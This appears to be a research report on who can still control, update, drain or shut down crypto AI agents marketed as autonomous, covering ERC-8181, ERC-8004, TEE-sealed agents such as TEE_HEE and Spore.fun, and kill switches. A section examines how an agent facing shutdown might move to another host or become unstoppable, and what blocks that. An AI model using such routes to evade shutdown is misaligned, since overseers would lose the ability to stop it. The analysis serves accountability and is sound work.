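With a timeout of 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, an agent that submits its last proof on 1 March becomes recoverable on 31 March. The delay prevents a nominee from taking over after a brief server failure. It also prevents anyone from using this function to stop an agent quickly.

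The recovery mechanism in Antoine's article wouldn't stop an agent from wasting its money if the agent kept submitting proofs, even though the article presents recovery as an answer to an agent that "goes rogue" in this way. An agent could send a payment every hour and a proof every week, and the nominee couldn't use recovery to stop it. Somebody would first need to remove the executor's permissions or stop it from reporting.

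A person who runs the agent's server could switch it off, which would stop the proofs and let the nominee recover the agent after the timeout. If the server's operator is also the nominee, they could take control by switching off the server and waiting. A short timeout makes this easier, but a long one leaves the assets inaccessible for longer after a genuine failure.

It is unclear exactly what control the nominee gains, or who can change the nominee after setup. Antoine describes recovery as the end of autonomous operation, when a human regains control. If an executor can replace the nominee, an agent might be able to remove this check on itself. Otherwise, whoever chose the nominee has given that person a lasting claim on the agent.

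### Whether an ERC-8181 agent owns itself

The phrase is accurate in a narrow sense. With an ordinary token-bound account, the NFT's owner can sell the NFT, and the wallet goes with it. Ethernal's *What does it mean to sell an AI agent* states that an attempt to sell an ERC-8181 agent fails because "The agent owns itself" and there is nothing to transfer. The loop does prevent outsiders from selling an NFT they don't hold.

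A developer who holds the key of an executor that can move assets can spend the agent's money at any time. The NFT stays in its own account, so the agent would still "own itself" after the developer had emptied the account of its money. Cyan and Ruderman recommend keeping the keys in sealed hardware but don't require it, and they label deployments without that protection "trust-dependent".

When setting up the loop, the developer must appoint an executor before moving the NFT into its account, according to Antoine. A developer who forgets can't add one later, and then neither a person nor the agent's program can operate the NFT.

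Antoine suggests testing a claim of self-ownership by reading the contract's `ExecutorSet` events. If a person's account ever had `MANAGE_EXECUTORS`, he considers the claim conditional at best. The test is useful but incomplete. A person with only `TRANSFER_ASSETS` could also take the agent's money, and the events show addresses and permissions but not whether a person or a program holds the key. A fuller check would include the nominee, the timeout and whether anyone can upgrade the ERC-8181 contract. These settings are unconfirmed for the test deployment.

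Whoever controls the program also has influence that executor permissions don't record. An anchor stores only a hash and a link on the blockchain, while the memory itself is stored elsewhere. Somebody with access to the server could alter the memory or instructions. Checking against the old hash could show that something had changed, but the hash couldn't prevent the change or restore the missing data.

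### Who can upgrade the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a more widely deployed proposal for finding agents and judging whether to trust them. It has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation of agents' work. The official collection, Ethereum Improvement Proposals, lists it as a draft. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) gives addresses for the identity and reputation registries on several main networks, including Ethereum and Base. In April 2026, the validation registry was still only on test networks.

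The identity registry issues an NFT for each agent. Under Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*, whoever owns the NFT owns the agent's entry and can transfer it or let somebody else manage it. The registry also stores a wallet address for the agent. Quicknode (2026) warns that people often confuse this wallet with the address that owns the NFT. A person can own the entry while the agent holds the key to the wallet, and selling the entry doesn't by itself hand over that key.

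The deployed identity registry is a proxy that passes calls to replaceable code. Mantlescan, the block explorer for the Mantle network, lists the contract as `ERC1967Proxy` and matches its code to the contract at the same address on Avalanche. A developer kit described in Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0* calls the registry `IdentityRegistryUpgradeable`.

Quicknode reports that the developers used `CREATE2`, a deployment method that calculates a contract's address from the deploying contract, a chosen number and the new contract's creation code. If they used the same deploying contract and number on every network, the shared address means that the proxies started with identical code. The proxies could have different implementations now, because an upgrade on one network doesn't automatically change the others.

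It is unconfirmed who can upgrade the registries. It might be one key, a multisig or nobody. The proxy code that Mantlescan displays has no upgrade function, so any such function would have to be in the implementation, as in a UUPS proxy. A reader could get the implementation's address from the standard storage slot of the proxy at `0x8004A169FB4a3325136EB29fA0ceB6D2e539a432`, read the implementation's `_authorizeUpgrade` check and then look up the owner or role it refers to. The reader would have to repeat this on every network and for the reputation registry, which has a different address.

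Quicknode describes an agent's entry as permanent, and the developer kit describes its identifier as "censorship-resistant". Both descriptions depend on whether anyone can still upgrade the identity registry. Someone with that power could add code that deletes entries, gives them to other owners or changes the wallet addresses. A customer who relied on the registry for an agent's payment address might then pay a stranger. The upgrade wouldn't move money already in the agent's wallet or stop its program.

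A developer who signs as Tiago / Dinamic.eth raised a related objection in the forum discussion *ERC-8004 in production*. He argued that a single registry gives one owner control over agent identity on an entire chain, so a stolen admin key would affect every collection of agents. His team uses a separate registry for each NFT collection instead. A problem in one would leave the others intact, but customers would need an extra step to find the right registry.

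Tiago has an interest in promoting his own design, which also has an administrator. Only the owner of his factory contract can create a registry, and a collection can be marked as delisted in the factory's records. He says delisted agents remain valid on the blockchain. Another participant in the discussion objected to ERC-8004's upgradeable contract but expected people to keep using it because it was already well known.

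## Agents sealed in hardware and the power to update them

The ERC-8181 proposal recommends keeping an agent's keys in sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that no person can sign in the agent's place. Phala, which rents out such hardware, advertises agents whose code, data and memory are "sealed from everyone, including the cloud provider or its creator."

The seal protects a program while it runs, but someone may still be able to replace the program with a new version, and someone can always switch off the machine.

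### How a sealed program makes its own key

Normally, a developer setting up an agent generates a private key and copies it to a server. Even if the developer deletes the original, they can't prove that they kept no other copy. In a TEE, the program generates the key after it has started, publishes the wallet's address and keeps the key in memory that the processor encrypts.

Nous Research and Phala both use Intel TDX, which seals a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one). The host can start or stop the virtual machine but can't look inside it.

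Sealing alone isn't enough, because a program that printed its key to a public log would run in a TEE just as well as an honest one. Outsiders need to know which code is inside, and they can find out through remote attestation. Phala's *dstack Whitepaper* explains how this works in dstack, an open-source system for running ordinary server software in TEEs. As the virtual machine starts, each layer of software is hashed before it runs, and the hardware keeps the results in registers:

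| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The firmware that starts the virtual machine |
| RTMR0 | The machine's configuration, such as its memory and devices |
| RTMR1 | The Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | The kernel together with the system files it loads |
| RTMR3 | The application and its key-management system |

Software can't set an RTMR register to a value of its choice. It can only extend the register, which mixes the new measurement with the old contents:

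`new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new measurement)`

A program that starts late therefore can't erase the record of what ran before it. The hardware can then issue a quote, a signed certificate that lists the registers. It also has a field that the program fills in itself, for example with its wallet address. An outsider who wants to check an agent would:

1. confirm that the quote's signature leads back to Intel and that the machine's firmware is up to date;
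2. build the published source code and calculate its measurements;
3. compare them with those in the quote;
4. read the source code to make sure that it never releases the key;
5. compare the address in the quote with the agent's wallet.

Few buyers could do the fourth step themselves. A quote also describes the machine only at the moment the hardware signed it, so an old quote doesn't show what the machine is running today.

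The method also depends on the hardware resisting attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, discusses TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment that fits in a briefcase. The post estimates that the attack would cost $1,000 and take 15 minutes for someone with physical access to the machine. The attack targets the keys that sign quotes, and someone who stole them could certify a program that never ran in a TEE. The main protection is guards and locked doors at the data centre.

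### An email account, an X account and a wallet

In 2024, developers from Nous Research, Teleport and Flashbots released TEE_HEE, a bot on X with no connection to any token. They wanted to prove that no person was writing its posts or could log in to its account. The wallet was easy to secure because the program could generate the key itself, but the X account was harder because a person had opened it and knew the password.

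The developers handed over the accounts in four steps:

1. They gave the program the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that lets people open an account without any recovery option.
2. The program checked that no recovery option existed, generated a new password and changed the old one.
3. It used a browser inside the TEE to log in to X and change that password too. It then linked the X account to the Cock.li address, deleted any phone number, disconnected other apps and ended all existing sessions.
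4. It obtained an access token from X, which let it post without the browser, and began posting every 30 minutes.

Each deletion in the third step removed a way for developers to access the account. A developer with the linked phone could have reset the password, and one who was still logged in could have used the account without it.

The hardware issued a quote immediately after the password change, with the X account's name in the field that the program fills in. If the published code writes the name there only after taking over the account, a valid quote with that name shows that the takeover happened. Anyone could in principle rebuild the code and compare the measurements. The announcement made this harder by leaving "TODO" in place of links to the quote, the application image and the virtual machine image, although it linked to the code and a measurement at the end.

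The quote didn't cover the language model. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to model providers, and the developers acknowledged that they trusted it to do so faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter or a model provider could have returned human-written text. The experiment therefore gave good evidence that its developers weren't typing the posts, but weaker evidence that an AI was writing them.

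The developers also locked themselves out for only seven days. After that, the program printed the account credentials to a log so an administrator could recover the account or pass it to another AI. It is unclear whether the log included the wallet's key. The announcement mentions only account credentials and says elsewhere that the private key never leaves the TEE.

The team could stop the bot even during that week. Nous Research notes that the program ran on a single machine and that the team could "simply pull the power plug". If they had done so early, they might have lost the accounts, because the program had to keep running to release the passwords.

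### Who approves new code

To fix a fault in a sealed agent, a developer must replace its program. If the only copy of the wallet's key is in the old program's memory, replacing the program means losing access to the wallet. dstack avoids this with a key management service (KMS) that runs in its own TEEs. The KMS derives an application's keys from a root key and the application's permanent identifier, so a new version receives the same keys as the old one.

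This complicates the claim that no human holds the keys. No person needs to see a key, but the KMS can regenerate it for any authorized version. In the simpler of dstack's two designs, every KMS node has a full copy of the root key, so an attacker who broke into one node could derive the keys of every application. The other design splits the root key among several nodes.

A contract on Ethereum or Base, called DstackApp, determines which versions are entitled to the keys. Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* lists the three things it stores: an owner, a list of permitted code and a list of permitted machines. Each time the agent's virtual machine starts, the KMS goes through these checks:

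1. It verifies the machine's quote against Intel's certificates.
2. It looks up the hash of the application on the contract's list of permitted code.
3. It looks up the machine on the list of permitted machines, unless the contract allows any machine.
4. If everything matches, it sends the keys over an encrypted connection.

Only the owner can add code or machines to the lists. By default, the owner is the ordinary account that deployed the contract, so one private key controls updates until its holder transfers ownership to a multisig, a timelock or a DAO.

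Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* first says that every change of authorisation goes through a multisig and a timelock, but later on the same page it describes both as optional and says that an administrator's changes take effect immediately without them. For live products, it recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations and a delay of 24 to 72 hours.

After an update is approved, the agent keeps running the old version until it restarts. Phala's *Multisig Governance* describes the sequence for a contract with several signers. An operator prepares the update, the signers add its hash to the contract, and Phala's servers then restart the agent with the new code.

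### How an update can empty a sealed wallet

Suppose a sealed agent has $50,000 in its wallet, and one developer owns its DstackApp contract. The developer writes a new version of the agent that sends the whole balance to another address as soon as it starts, adds its hash to the contract's list and restarts the machine. The KMS finds the hash on the list and releases the wallet's key to the new version, which makes the payment.

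Whoever can approve new code can take the agent's money, even though they can't see its key. They don't have to break the hardware, and a quote from the new version would be genuine. The same would be true if the original program had generated its key at random and saved it on the machine's encrypted disk, because the disk's key also comes from the KMS.

*Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a post on the Flashbots forum, calls a similar threat the "stealthy deployer attack". In its example, a developer wins users' trust with harmless open-source code, then secretly replaces it with a version that copies out their private data. dstack's contract puts every new hash on the blockchain, which makes such a change harder to hide. But a hash shows only that the code is different, so observers can't work out what the new version does before it runs unless the owner publishes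 the source and imposes a delay.

The agent's behaviour might also change without a new hash. The hash covers a configuration file that names the settings the program may read from outside but apparently omits their values. If an agent takes its instructions or the address of its model from such a setting, whoever supplies the value could change what the agent does.

Software images are another possible weakness. As Phala points out, the configuration file's hash changes if someone edits an image's version tag in the file. But it doesn't change if the publisher attaches the same tag to a different image, which is usually possible. The file should therefore identify each image by the image's own hash. Phala's documentation describes the configuration's hash as SHA-256 on one page and keccak256 on another, so anyone recalculating it should use Phala's published tool.

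### Whether an owner can give up updates for good

Phala warns owners not to transfer the contract to an address that can't sign, because they would permanently lose the ability to update the agent. But a developer could do this deliberately to end updates.

An owner could probably end updates more cleanly by renouncing ownership of the agent's DstackApp contract. DstackApp uses OpenZeppelin's upgradeable ownership module, according to *IAppAuthBasicManagement*, a proposed change to dstack's code (dmvt, 2026), and the standard version of that module has a `renounceOwnership()` function. None of the management functions that dmvt lists is specifically for ending updates, and it is unconfirmed whether any particular agent's owner has renounced ownership.

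To renounce ownership credibly, a developer would first need to prepare the contract. The list of permitted code can contain several versions, and old ones stay on it until the owner calls `removeComposeHash`. If a faulty version were still listed when the owner renounced, anyone able to restart the agent could bring that version back, and nobody could remove it from the list. The owner would also have to decide whether to call `setAllowAnyDevice`, because without it the agent could never move to a machine that wasn't already on the list of allowed devices.

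DstackApp is itself a proxy, so someone may be able to replace its rules. Renouncing ownership is enough only if the same owner holds that upgrade power. A reader would have to check the live contract to find out, as with any other proxy.

Phala also has some control above the level of the individual application. It operates KmsAuth, a shared contract that keeps a list of approved operating-system images, although the documentation page that describes this contract also claims that there is "no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle" of the process. KmsAuth also records the programs that KMS nodes may run, and *Verifying TEE Applications*, a Flashbots forum guide, starts its checks with this contract. If Phala removed an agent's operating-system image from the approved list, the agent would presumably receive no keys at its next start, even if its own contract had no owner.

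Outside reviews of dstack can't settle these questions about a live agent. For zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), two consultants examined parts of two codebases between 26 May and 13 June.

### What Spore.fun's agents did without their creators

Spore.fun went further than TEE_HEE by giving sealed agents a way to earn money and reproduce. Marvin Tong and his team at Phala launched it in December 2024, and Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is the best account of what happened. It draws on four months of posts and blockchain records and on hour-long interviews with two of the developers.

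Each agent ran on the Eliza software in Phala's TEEs. It launched its own token on Pump.fun, a Solana launchpad. It also created its login details for X inside the TEE and posted to attract buyers. Its treasury was supposed to pay for its computing. If the token's market value reached $500,000, the agent's program created a child with a new wallet, a new token and a modified copy of its own settings. An agent that didn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

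Hu and Rong observed every stage of this cycle. The original agent produced 17,214 posts between January and April 2025, mostly replies. Four more generations followed, with two, six, four and one children respectively. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. These results show that the program could post, launch tokens and reproduce without a person carrying out each step.

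The agents evolved partly because their developers kept rewriting the code for reproduction. Automated traders watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each child's token in the same block, which wiped out what Hu and Rong call Generation 1. The developers then wrote a patch that spread the money across seven possible launches and kept the one these traders had affected least. When ordinary buyers complained, the developers replaced the patch with a system that tested several launches and announced an address only once the buying looked natural.

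The episode with the first two children, Adam and Eve, is also weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. They had identical code, but Adam posted that he wanted no human-interaction features in his descendants, while Eve welcomed ideas from the community. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the conversations stored in each agent's memory and to chance in the model's output. A person, Tong, then wrote the memo that turned these posts into separate economic rules for the two families.

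The developers also had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. Hu and Rong don't explain how it worked. It might have been a function in the program, a removal from the list of permitted code or the power to stop the machines. They also don't identify an update contract or its owner, so it is unconfirmed whether Spore.fun used dstack's on-chain authorisation, and whether the developers could change a living agent or only the code for the next generation.

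The kill switch is hard to reconcile with the project's claim that people were spectators, because the agents kept operating only as long as their developers chose not to use it. Its existence doesn't show that anyone intervened in an agent's daily decisions, and Hu and Rong report no case of that.

### Lit Protocol's comparison with an upgradeable contract

Lit Protocol runs a service that stores private keys in sealed hardware and signs with them according to programmed rules. The company's *Crypto Agents* compares an agent to an upgradeable contract when the developer controls the agent's key. It argues that an agent "isn't truly autonomous" if someone can "pull the plug".

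A developer with the agent's key and a team with an upgrade key can both override what they have published without anyone else's consent. But the developer's key is worse for outsiders. A payment that the developer signs looks the same on the blockchain as one that the agent signs, whereas replacing a contract's code changes a stored address that anyone can read. A developer also can't prove that they have given up the key, but a team can prove that it has renounced an upgrade power.

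A developer with the key can spend the agent's money but can't change its program, while an upgrade can rewrite all the rules of a contract. A sealed agent with a DstackApp owner is the closest match to an upgradeable contract, because that owner can replace the program and, through it, spend the money. As with a contract, the change leaves a public record, and the owner can accept a delay or renounce the power.

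Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* explains that Lit's own service uses dstack and that a Safe controlled by Lit owns the service's DstackApp contract. Any two of four signers can approve new code, and no timelock delays it. The signers are supposed to rebuild the code, check where it came from and review the changes before approving it.

Lit as an organisation can replace the program that guards its customers' keys, because it controls the Safe and also deploys the software. Its claim that "no single party at all" can push code to this system is true of individual signers, since an update needs two of them and a separate deployment, but not of the company. By Lit's own comparison, an agent that uses the hosted service depends on something upgradeable. Customers can avoid Lit's control over updates by running the software themselves and choosing their own signers.

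Lit also reports that a different Safe, controlled by Phala, owns the shared Phala contract on Base and requires two of three signatures. Lit's signers therefore can't govern the whole system either.

Whether anyone can stop an agent by "pulling the plug" is a stricter test than whether anyone controls its key or code. TEE_HEE would have failed this test from its first day. Even an agent that nobody could update would fail if one company owned the computer it ran on.

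### Who can still stop a sealed agent

Several parties can stop a sealed agent or cut off something it needs, and most of them don't need access to its keys.

| Party | How it can intervene | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware's host | Switch off the machine | The money in the wallet, which nobody can spend until an approved copy starts or somebody recovers the key |
| The model provider | Refuse requests or return different text | The program and its keys, without a model to choose its actions |
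| The account platform | Suspend the profile or restrict its access | The program, its wallet and any other accounts |
| Whoever pays the bills | Stop paying for computing or the model | The agent, until its credit runs out |
| The owner of the update contract | Approve different code, or remove the current version from the list | The running copy, until it restarts |

Removing a version is a slow way for the owner to stop an agent. The KMS stops releasing keys to that version, but a copy already running presumably still has its keys in memory. To stop it immediately, the owner would need the host's help. If the owner has set a timelock, Phala's recommended arrangement doesn't let anyone skip the delay, even in an emergency.

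One company can fill several of these roles. According to Hu and Rong, Spore.fun's language model ran in Phala's TEE cluster along with the agents. Phala could therefore have cut off both the program and the model, in addition to any kill switch its developers held. TEE_HEE divided these roles between OpenRouter, which handled the model, and the team, which controlled the machine.

X had power over both projects. According to Hu and Rong, it limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools. In April 2025 it introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts that let it suspend bots it considered manipulative. The phone number requirement brings back the kind of human contact detail that TEE_HEE's program had deleted from its account.

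An agent that pays from its own treasury depends less on a single sponsor, but it still needs income. Spore.fun's agents relied on traders buying their tokens. When traders lost interest, an agent could run out of money without anyone deciding to stop it.

### Whether an agent could move to another host

Hu and Rong describe markets where programs can buy computing power with cryptocurrency, and raise the possibility that an agent threatened with shutdown might rent another machine. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) goes much further, arguing that an agent on such infrastructure can go bankrupt but can't die, and that anyone could revive it decades later by sending it money. If its owner had died or lost the keys, the paper argues, there would be no kill switch to use.

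Hu and Fangting call their paper speculative design, and it centres on a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035. They cite Spore.fun as a sign that the idea is no longer hypothetical. But the earlier study of the project, which Botao Amber Hu co-wrote, found that Spore.fun's developers could terminate any agent.

The technical evidence partly supports the idea. Older TEE designs tied encrypted data to one processor, so an agent's data was useless anywhere else. dstack's keys come from the KMS instead, so an agent can restore an encrypted backup on any machine that its contract permits. Phala's tools can also create a second copy on another machine, and if that copy was already running, switching off one host wouldn't stop the agent.

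The move has to be prepared before the shutdown, because a program that is already off can't rent a computer, and a person or another program has to start the replacement. A key that existed only in the first machine's memory would be gone by then, which Phala acknowledges in a proposal with the security project Fairblock for backing up such keys. TEE_HEE ran on one machine and had no second copy, and Hu and Rong describe no Spore.fun agent that moved to escape a shutdown.

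The agent would also need permission to move to a new machine. Under dstack's default arrangement, the contract's owner must approve each new machine before the KMS will release keys to it, so an owner who wanted to stop the agent could refuse. The agent could move without asking only if the owner had already allowed any machine or had made the agent the owner. Even then, it would still need the KMS.

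Letting the agent run on any machine makes it harder to stop but makes its secrets easier to steal. An attacker could offer it a cheap computer in a private building and then extract them with a physical attack such as TEE.fail. A large data centre would protect the agent better against such attacks, but its operator could switch the agent off.

Moving to another host wouldn't restore a suspended X account or make a model provider accept the agent's requests. Hu and Fangting expect people to restrict ownerless agents from outside by removing them from websites, denying them outside data or getting stablecoin issuers to freeze the agents' money. If an agent kept all its savings in one stablecoin, the issuer could leave it unable to pay any host.

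## What the retained powers can stop, compared across the cases

Sealed agents depend on several parties, and most projects that sell, fund or run agents also split control among several parties. The table compares what people can do to each part of fourteen projects. A dash means the design has no such part, and "unknown" means the answer is unconfirmed. The contract powers listed for Virtuals and Capx come from audited source code, so the live contracts may differ. The table omits Wasabi, Lit Protocol and the ERC-8004 registries because they provide services to agents but don't issue or run them.

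| Project | Token | Launchpad | Wallet | Runtime | Who holds these powers | Threshold or delay | Known use | Autonomy claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | None known | None known | Move the money | Choose among the model's drafts | Ayrey, later also a foundation | Unknown | Foundation sold tokens | The bot writes all its own posts |
| Virtuals (hosted agents) | Set trading taxes | Choose the code of future tokens | Empty it through the NFT vault | Stop or alter the agent | Virtuals runs the servers; contract admins unknown | Unknown | Launch code replaced, January 2025 | Autonomous planning |
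| Capx | None | Launch tokens, upgrade the factory | Unknown | Unknown | Factory's owner, identity unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agentverse | Unknown | Change at least the launch fee | Unknown | Stop a hosted agent, edit its code | Multisig for the fee; Fetch.ai and the user for the runtime | Multisig, threshold unknown | Unknown | No human needed to launch a token |
| Clanker | Edit metadata, redirect fees | Approve modules for new tokens | — | — | Token creators; Clanker team | Unknown | Fees on older tokens changed, November 2025 | None known |
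| ai16z | Mint, perhaps only after a vote | Unknown | Spend the fund's money | Run the agent | Walters and partners; signers unknown | Unknown | Token replaced, 2025; treasury spent, 2026 | An AI completely manages the fund |
| AIXBT | Unknown | Same as Virtuals | Order payments from the dashboard | Close the dashboard, change servers | Maintainers | Unknown | March 2025 | "Autonomous" in a press report |
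| Owockibot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Cut its internet access | Creator | Unknown | February 2026 | Unknown |
| Bankr | Unknown | Stop launches through Bankr | Block transactions | Cut access to models | Bankr; Privy for signing | Unknown | May 2026 | "Self-sustaining" agents |
| Olas | — | Change how services register | Recover it after termination, with the right module | Switch off instances | DAO; service owner; operators | Six minutes at most for a DAO upgrade | DAO upgrade, June 2026 | Unknown |
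| TON agentic wallets | — | — | Revoke the agent's key, withdraw the balance | None through the wallet | Wallet's owner | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| ERC-8181 test agent | — | — | Recover it after a timeout | Unknown | Nominee, identity unknown | Timeout, length unknown | Unknown | The agent owns itself |
| TEE_HEE | — | — | Unknown | Switch off the machine | Developers | Seven days for the account passwords, none for the machine | Unknown | No person can post or log in |
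| Spore.fun | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | End any agent | Developers; Phala as host | Unknown | Breeding code rewritten; use of the kill switch unknown | Evolves "without human intervention" |

After the thefts at AIXBT, Owockibot and Bankr, the operators responded through their control of servers and credentials. Teams used their contract powers for slower work, such as repairing a launch or changing fees, and no team in the table is known to have paused an agent's token. The server and credential interventions became public because of the thefts. When a team restarts a server or edits a prompt without such an incident, outsiders have nothing to find, so an "unknown" under "known use" is weak evidence that the team hasn't used its powers.

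The wallet powers differ in whether they block spending, remove funds, or do both. Bankr's lockdown stopped payments without moving anyone's balance. A TON owner can stop the agent from spending and withdraw whatever is left. Whoever controls the Virtuals vault could probably take an agent's entire balance while the agent kept posting.

The delay before a retained power can be used is known only for Olas, TON and TEE_HEE, and TON has none. In most of the other cases, one person may be able to use the power immediately.

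### Three kinds of mismatch

Some claims conflict with a permission that somebody holds. The clearest example is Fetch.ai's "immutable" launch fee, which a multisig can change. The claim that Spore.fun's agents evolve without human intervention fails because the developers rewrote the code for reproduction. The developers' kill switch alone would contradict only the stronger claim that nobody can intervene. Bankr's "self-custodied" wallets may be another example, depending on whether customers could export their keys during the lockdown.

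Other claims are true of the token but not of the agent. Nobody can change the code of a Clanker token, and on Agentverse nobody should be able to withdraw a graduated token's original liquidity. A seller can truthfully say so even if one person can switch off the agent, but a buyer would be wrong to assume that the agent is as permanent as the token. Saying that the ERC-8181 test agent "owns itself" could mislead people in a similar way, because the phrase describes the agent's NFT and not the executor's key.

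The remaining claims are too vague to test. Luna's "autonomous" streaming, ai16z's "high degree of autonomy" and Bankr's "self-sustaining" agents don't specify which decisions or costs they cover, so almost any arrangement would fit them. ai16z's slogan about a fund completely managed by an AI was easier to test, because a single trade chosen by a person would have refuted it.

Narrow claims did better. For example, TEE_HEE's developers claimed only that nobody could log in to the bot's accounts for seven days. They explained how to check this and admitted what the claim didn't cover.

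### What a testable claim of full autonomy would specify

Researchers also use "autonomous" for agents that someone may still be able to shut down. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of academic papers, Ethereum standards and 20 industry projects, defines fully autonomous agents as those that plan and act independently, manage their own funds and sign transactions without human approval. Its example is Billy Bets, which places sports bets around the clock. The paper uses a separate scale for the basis of trust that an agent will work correctly. One option on that scale is "custodial", meaning that a trusted operator runs the agent.

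An agent can therefore be fully autonomous in this sense even if its operator can switch it off. The survey's formal model has the same gap. It lists the keys an agent controls but doesn't record whether anyone else has copies.

A claim of independence from people would have to cover what others can do to the agent. To be checkable, it would need to specify:

1. the exact agent, including a hash of its program, the version of its model and the addresses of its token, wallets and contracts on every chain;
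2. everyone who can change, pause or empty each of those contracts, with the signers, threshold, modules and delay, and the block at which somebody checked them;
3. who supplies the computer, the model and the online accounts, and what the agent can still do if any of them refuses;
4. who can recover the agent or its money, and after how long;
5. how long the claim holds, and whether anyone can end that period early;
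6. what evidence supports each part, and what observation would prove it false.

Full autonomy in the strict sense requires that no person or company appear under the second or fourth point, and that the agent be able to survive a refusal by any single supplier under the third. None of the fourteen projects has published enough to show that it meets this standard, and TEE_HEE's developers said that theirs did not.

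The third point is hard to satisfy for technical reasons. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* separates three kinds of protection a computer can offer: keeping data secret, running the program correctly and staying available. Blockchains are very good at staying available but don't keep data secret by default. Sealed hardware can keep a key secret and protect the program, but its host can turn it off. An independent agent needs all three protections, so it has to combine several systems, each with its own operators.

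Evidence that a model made a particular decision is also expensive. Xia and colleagues compare three ways to obtain it:

- **Cryptographic proof.** This requires no trust in a company, but one system needed up to 15 minutes to prove a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Another took 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 8 billion. At that rate, proving a 100-token post would take a little over four hours.
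- **Challenge period.** Everyone accepts the result unless somebody disputes it in time. This works for models with 7 billion parameters on an ordinary PC, but no result is final until the period ends.
- **Sealed hardware.** This is the fastest method and the most common in industry, but users have to trust the manufacturer.

The survey concludes that none of these yet gives strong enough guarantees for high-stakes decisions by large language models. Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, and a person could have written "buy this token" in that input.

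### How many deployed contracts a team can change

The projects in the table are a small selection that came to light through thefts, audits and lawsuits. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, the most complete of the larger Ethereum studies, examined all 50.8 million contracts deployed by 1 September 2022 and identified proxies by how they behaved in transactions. It found that 14.2 percent of contracts were proxies and that 32.2 percent of proxies allowed upgrades, which implies that about 4.6 percent of all contracts, or some 2.3 million, were upgradeable. The study seems to have classified proxy types from a sample, so the 32.2 percent figure may be off by a few points.

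*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found a similar share, 3 percent of 44 million contracts. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) reported a much smaller number, 43,650 upgradeable proxies, after running a detection tool on 60.3 million contracts collected in 2023. That count includes identical contracts only once and excludes those made by factories, so dividing it by 60.3 million would give a percentage too low to be meaningful.

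Few teams in one sample had used their power to upgrade. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) started with 44,282 proxies on Ethereum and found the implementation addresses of 32,186. Only 583 of these (1.81 percent) had ever switched to new code, although one had used 25 different implementations. The sample probably missed many upgrades, since the 2025 study of upgrades counted far more changed contracts, though it also covered BNB Smart Chain. A team that has never upgraded its contract can still do so, as can a thief who gains control of the upgrade power.

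Counting contracts equally doesn't show how much money they hold. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined the 500 contracts with the largest ETH balances to find out what an attacker could take with a quantum computer able to work out private keys. It classed a contract as subject to an admin key if its event log recorded an upgrade, a change of admin or a transfer of ownership. These contracts held about 2.5 million ETH.

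This method can both overcount and undercount exposed contracts. OpenZeppelin's ownership module logs a transfer when an owner renounces ownership, so a contract that nobody controls could count as exposed. A contract that uses only roles logs different events, so it could count as safe. The method also doesn't distinguish a single key from a five-person multisig, although that distinction matters less against a quantum attacker, who could break the signers' keys one after another.

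None of these figures measures how many contracts depend on a single key. To find out, researchers would have to check the owner and role holders of every contract.

The percentages apply only loosely to agent tokens because they describe Ethereum's main chain, and many agent tokens trade on Base or Solana. Launchpads also distort any count. If a launchpad has one upgradeable factory and 9,999 fixed clones, only 0.01 percent of its contracts are upgradeable, but the factory's administrator may set the terms of every future token.

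Factories are also common outside launchpads. According to *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025), 11 deployers created half of all live contracts on Ethereum, and the top 100 created more than 80 percent. Most of these deployers were contracts. Eight of the top ten created proxies that would pose a significant risk if a thief took over the owner's account.

### What two studies of AI tokens found

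*AI-Based Crypto Tokens: The Illusion of Decentralized AI?* (Mafrur, 2025) examines whether the leading AI tokens offer anything beyond what centralised AI services provide. According to Xia and colleagues' summary, most of the projects offer only an illusion of decentralised AI. Their tokens are used mainly for speculation, and most of the computing happens off the blockchain, which does little more than coordinate work and handle payments.

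Mafrur studied tokens meant to power AI platforms and services rather than tokens tied to one agent. The finding about computing still applies well to agent tokens, because GAME, AIXBT and Bankr all depend on ordinary servers. But several independent operators can share an Olas service, which also runs off-chain, so off-chain computing doesn't require control by one company.

The finding about speculation needs separate evidence for agents. Xia and colleagues cite Lennart Ante's survey of 306 projects, in which 44 percent were agents driven by memes and market sentiment and 13 percent were for trading and analytics. This suggests that many agent tokens have even less practical use than the tokens Mafrur examined, though a project's category is only a rough guide to what holders do with its token.

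Of the 20 projects that Xia and colleagues examined themselves, 13 had listed tokens. In February 2026, Virtuals was worth $409 million, about 90 percent of the combined market value of the 13, while most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million. Any average across the 13 would therefore mostly describe Virtuals. The $409 million appears to be the value of VIRTUAL, the platform's currency, not of the agents' own tokens.

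The 20 projects were chosen as representative examples, not at random, and only Virtuals and Olas also appear in the table above. The survey identifies Virtuals' trust mechanism as escrow, in which a contract holds a payment between two agents until the work is done. Escrow protects the agents from each other but doesn't limit what the company can do to an agent on its servers.

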